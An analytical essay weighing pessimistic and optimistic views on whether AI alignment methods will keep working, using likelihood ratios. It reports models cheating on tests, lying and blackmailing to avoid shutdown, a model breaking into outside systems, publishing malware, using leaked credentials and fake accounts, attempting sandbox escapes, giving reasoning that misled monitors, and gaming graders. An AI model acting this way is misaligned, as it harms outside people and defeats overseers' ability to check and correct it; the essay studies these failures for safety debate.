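Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everybody. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could lead to good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy. People then invented sweeteners that contain none. They also argue that developers can practise only on AI that is too weak to take over, while their methods must work the first time on AI that is strong enough. Engineers face a similar problem with a space probe, which they can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch.

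Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, thinks the problem "increasingly looks solvable". In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) says he was nervous early in 2025. Developers were relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and the resulting models cheated on programming tests, lied and were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He wrote a worried memo to his colleagues, which he now says "didn't age well".

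His evidence comes mainly from automated audits. In these, one AI system invents a situation, such as an imminent shutdown, to try to provoke a model into behaving badly, and a second system judges the result. Anthropic's models improved considerably on these audits between May and November 2025. Some fairly simple additions to their training almost eliminated blackmail and similar behaviour.

His colleague Evan Hubinger has much the same evidence but is more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) says that most current models are pretty well aligned. He would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical person. But he thinks developers have so far met only easy versions of the problem, in which people can read what a model did and see what was wrong with it. He thanks Leike, among others, for comments on the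 essay, so they have evidently discussed it.

### Three meanings of "keep working"

Some of the disagreement disappears once we define the question. It could mean any of the following:

- Will the techniques of 2026 work unchanged on models far more capable than people?
- Will developers be able to go on finding failures and fixing them as models improve?
- Will present techniques last long enough to produce a trustworthy AI that can invent better ones?

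Leike doesn't claim that the answer to the first question is yes. He expects many current methods to stop working properly once people no longer understand what models are doing, and he says nobody has solved that problem. His optimism depends on the last question. He argues that developers don't have to align superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. Hubinger calls this a very good plan but doubts it will be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares reject it because they think an AI able to solve the problem would be too capable to trust.

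A forecasting question might read: "Within a year of the first AI that outperforms the best human alignment researchers, will its developer report that the AI deliberately sabotaged their work?" A yes would be strong evidence for the pessimists, but a no would be weaker evidence for Leike, because undetected sabotage would also produce a no.

### The first premise on which they part

Leike's argument has roughly four premises:

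1. Present models mostly behave well, and developers can correct most of the failures they find.
2. Much more capable models will do things that people cannot check.
3. Before then, developers can build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and that they have reason to trust.
4. This AI will find techniques that work where people cannot check, and will find them in time.

Leike and Hubinger accept premises 1 and 2. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept them too, since their argument is about what happens later. The first clear disagreement is over premise 3, and it depends on how much people can infer from a model's good behaviour in situations they can check about its behaviour elsewhere.

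*Disagreements about Alignment*, an essay on how the field could resolve its disputes, says that perhaps the biggest barrier to agreement is that researchers differ on how much success with weaker AI systems tells us about more capable ones. At one extreme, a researcher could believe that a method that aligns weaker systems will also align AI as capable as people. At the other, a researcher could believe that success on weaker systems tells us nothing about whether the method will keep working. This disagreement also affects how people judge companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic looks great to anyone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, but that if the problems are much harder than that, "things look rather grim for everyone".

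We can express this disagreement as a likelihood ratio. Suppose a listener gives premise 3 a 50% chance, and models then improve on audits for a year. An optimist might say this improvement had a 90% chance of happening if premise 3 is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The ratio is 3, so the listener should move to 75%. A pessimist might say 90% in both cases, since a model that merely seeks approval would also learn to pass audits. The listener should then stay at 50%, even after ten more years of good audits. The two sides would do better to argue about how likely the improvement is if premise 3 is false than about the audit results.

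Leike and Hubinger seem to disagree mainly about the order of events. Leike expects models to become automated researchers through many small improvements, which would let developers improve their safeguards at the same pace. He also expects alignment researchers to understand what such a model is doing, because it will be working in their own field. Hubinger thinks developers may have to solve some of the hard problems before they can trust an automated researcher at all. If he is right, automated researchers will arrive too late to help with those problems.

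### What they expected beforehand

Hubinger gave probabilities early in 2024, which makes him unusually easy to check. He considered three ways in which training might produce a dangerously misaligned model:

| Cause | Chance of a catastrophic problem, early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict huge amounts of text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | no new figure |
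| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world, such as running a business | 20–25% | no new figure |

He lowered the first figure because models trained only to predict text have remained predictors, with no goals of their own, even as developers made them much larger. This weakens his case only slightly. If we take the middle of each range and treat the three causes as independent, the chance that at least one is catastrophic falls from 37% to 34%. Most of his concern was about training on long tasks, because getting money and influence helps with almost any of them, and he thinks developers have barely begun that training.

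Leike made a more general prediction in 2023, when he told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that his approach was "pretty likely going to work". One of his reasons was that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. His 2025 memo suggests he had since become less confident, so the improvement later that year was better than he had feared. Yudkowsky and Soares say little about the years before a catastrophe, so few results from present models can count strongly for or against their view.

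None of the four published a probability for any of the 2026 findings discussed below. Anyone who uses those findings therefore has to estimate afterwards how surprised each side should have been, and can easily skew that estimate in favour of their own side.

### Break-ins during safety tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to enter a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

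In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public repository from which people install most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

The model's written reasoning had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In July Anthropic had accepted this and called the incidents closer to operational failures. Its researchers then restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Making the surroundings look more real had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, which saw each piece of evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and concluded that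 the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

Pessimists can point out that one of the most capable models behaved worst and that Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning. This weakens Leike's case in particular, because those audits were his main evidence, though he had called them very imperfect. Hubinger had written that earlier misalignment was easy to spot because models stated it openly in their reasoning, and that this would probably change. Here the reasoning misled both people and software. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when researchers hid the reasoning from it. But the model did not conceal its actions or pursue any goal other than the exercise.

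Leike's side can point out that Anthropic found a likely contributing cause and a remedy. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on some impossible tasks that reward a model for stopping, but it released a version trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable. It now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers added a wider range of such tasks to the training of a half-trained copy of the model, and its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The released version scored 4.1.

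Anthropic also built simulations of the incidents and ran eight models through them, listed here roughly from oldest to newest:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to escape a restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
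| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to escape have clearly become rarer, but harmful actions have not. On harmful actions, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. An optimist who compares the newest models only with Mythos 5 will see rapid progress, and a pessimist who leaves out the escape attempts will see none. Anthropic warns against ranking the models precisely on these tests, because the results depend on how the automated auditor works.

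### Better training or better test-taking

A separate incident led to a more useful disagreement. The UK's AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that newer models behaved better but disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised they were being tested.

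This is a version of the dispute over premise 3 that researchers can study now. If the models behave better because of training, the improvement may last when nobody is checking, but if they behave better because they recognize tests, it may exist only in tests. Leike offers some evidence for training. When Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 quick to suspect a test, the model became less suspicious and better behaved. In the simulations, too, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 described their surroundings as fake less often than Mythos 5 did. But after the events of July, nobody should rely heavily on what a model writes about its surroundings.

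Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to develop a method that could provide a better test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which is meant to show whether a model does what its developers intend or whatever it expects its grader to reward. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave the same way, so observing good behaviour, however often, cannot distinguish them (the likelihood ratio is 1).

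Højmark and colleagues therefore separated what the grader rewards from what the company's leaders prefer. They trained two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set described the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task.

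| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what the grader rewarded. With a grader that rewards honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, and someone who saw only those results might have called it honest. The grader's influence also tended to grow over training for questions of programming style, which had nothing to do with honesty.

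These results support the pessimists' claim that good scores can come from the wrong goal. They also bear on the part of the problem that worries Hubinger most, since developers are using more reinforcement learning. But these versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the study doesn't show whether it would have removed the tendency. Højmark and colleagues argue that it might not, because a model that learns to predict its grader better will earn high rewards in safety training too, and the training will have nothing to correct.

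The same method could help with the disagreement between Anthropic and the institute. Researchers could train some copies of a new model on documents implying that such exercises are always tests, and other copies on documents implying that they often involve real systems. If both groups behaved equally well, better training would be the more likely explanation. If the second group behaved much worse or much better, the model's beliefs about whether it is being tested would matter a great deal. Before the experiment, both organisations could publish their predictions and their estimates of how likely the method is to miss an effect.

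### How far such findings should move a listener

Suppose a listener gives the pessimists' view a 20% chance of being right. She estimates that a serious failure like the one involving Mythos 5 had a 90% chance of appearing by now if they are right and a 60% chance if they are wrong. The second figure is high because Leike's side also expects failures along the way. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so her odds go from 1:4 to 1.5:4, and her credence rises from 20% to 27%.

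The alarming event has a small effect on her credence because both sides expected something like it. A year without any serious failure would have had a larger effect, lowering her credence to 6%, because the ratio would have been 0.1/0.4, or 1/4.

Four independent findings, each with a ratio of 1.5, would bring her to 56%. But the 2026 findings concern similar models with similar training, and several come from the same company. If the correlation between them is 0.5, she should move only to about 32%. Someone who collects examples of models behaving well should make the same correction in the other direction.

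Results that one side thinks very unlikely would be far more useful. A pessimist could say how surprised they would be if methods developed on small models prevented reward-seeking in a model trained for months on long business tasks. Leike could say how surprised he would be if an audited and trusted research model turned out to have sabotaged its work. As a step in this direction, Hubinger proposes that researchers deliberately build models with known flaws, including flaws caused by training on long tasks, and see which techniques find and remove them.

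### Who can judge alignment research

Leike's plan depends on AI that can do alignment research, and there is now direct evidence on whether it can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten failures in small open models, such as deception and a habit of flattering users. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

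Leike had predicted something like this in January, when he argued that automated researchers could make progress wherever people can measure it. The result is good evidence for that claim but much weaker evidence about premise 3, because people had already identified each failure and found a way to score it. Hubinger is worried about failures that nobody can yet detect.

Where there is no score, somebody has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that people would agree with those labels 77% of the time. Random guessing would do at least as well as the best model about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. When Sarah Wang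 repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

The results suggest that evaluation is not always the easier task. AI systems outdid experienced researchers at devising methods for measurable problems, yet could barely tell good proposals from bad ones. Leike foresaw that this kind of judgment might be a bottleneck. He suggests letting models try many ideas, filtering the results and repeating the interesting experiments. This should work when an experiment can reveal a bad idea. When it can't, the filtering depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose one proposal in ten is sound, and a judge classifies both sound and unsound proposals correctly 77% of the time. Only 27% of the proposals the judge approves will be sound. At 60% accuracy, only 14% will be.

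A reader who replied to Leike's essay raised a further problem. Science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model will tend to make the same ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two independent researchers.

We should also be cautious about the experts, because people's 77% score measures agreement with other experts' opinions, and nobody knows which proposals would help to align a much more capable AI. If most experts share a mistaken assumption, someone who rejects it will score badly on *TASTE* despite having better judgment. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that much of the field is in this position. A test of taste cannot show whether they are right, because the people who write its answer key are themselves part of the dispute.

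### The same verdict for different reasons

Companies and outside evaluators sometimes agree about how dangerous current AI models are, but their reasons matter as much as their conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's current models to be low. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations would very likely have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

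METR reviewed this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

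Both verdicts put the risk as low in the summer of 2026, but they lead to different forecasts. If the risk is low because models are well aligned, it could stay low as they improve, but if it is low because their abilities are limited, it will rise with every more capable model unless something else changes. Anthropic comes close to conceding this by listing, among its report's limitations, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Someone who counted METR's verdict as further support for Anthropic's conclusion would miss their disagreement about why the risk is low, which is the disagreement that matters most for the future.

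She should not treat the two as independent evidence either. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. But their opinion does add something, because they had read examples missing from the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

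Outsiders often cannot check such judgments. In November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

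Publishing everything might not settle these questions, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Still, a reader who can't see the evidence has to rely on the reviewers' honesty and track record. Companies could reduce this problem by showing the same confidential material to several evaluators with different opinions, who would each publish a separate verdict with probabilities. Evaluators who disagree about alignment in general might agree about what a particular document shows, or find exactly where their interpretations differ.

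### Choosing a precaution without agreeing on the risk

Governments and companies have to act before anyone resolves the dispute. It is uncertain how much acting would help, but some researchers think it could help a great deal. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports Greenblatt's view that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, and that the risk depends strongly on how hard people try to reduce it.

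Suppose the concerned expert and the sceptic both believe that a precaution would halve the risk of catastrophe. It might be to isolate dangerous tests from the internet and give outside evaluators full access to a company's monitoring. Both also consider the burden of taking this precaution as bad as a 0.05% chance of catastrophe.

| | Risk removed | Worth it at a cost of 0.05%? | Worth it at a cost of 1%? |
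|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned expert (20%) | 10 percentage points | Yes | Yes |
| Sceptic (0.12%) | 0.06 percentage points | Yes, just | No |

A precaution that halves the risk is worth taking if the risk is more than twice the loss the precaution causes. If that loss is 0.05%, the risk must be above 0.1%, and both experts put it higher than that. They can support the precaution together and still disagree about everything else. If the loss is 1%, as it might be for a long halt to AI development, the risk must be above 2%, and only the concerned expert puts it that high.

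The sceptic's agreement to the cheaper precaution depends on it removing at least 42% of the risk, while the concerned expert needs it to remove only 0.25%. A dispute about how well the precaution works could therefore change his decision much more easily than hers. Some pessimists might object to the precaution because they think audits and monitoring give companies false confidence to build more dangerous systems. They would expect it to raise the risk, and would reject it however little it cost.

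A listener who trusts both experts equally can take the cheaper precaution without deciding how to combine their estimates, but whether she should take the more expensive one depends on how she combines them. If she uses their average, about 10%, the more expensive precaution removes five percentage points of risk for a cost of one. If she uses the geometric mean, 1.7%, it removes only 0.85 points, slightly less than it costs.
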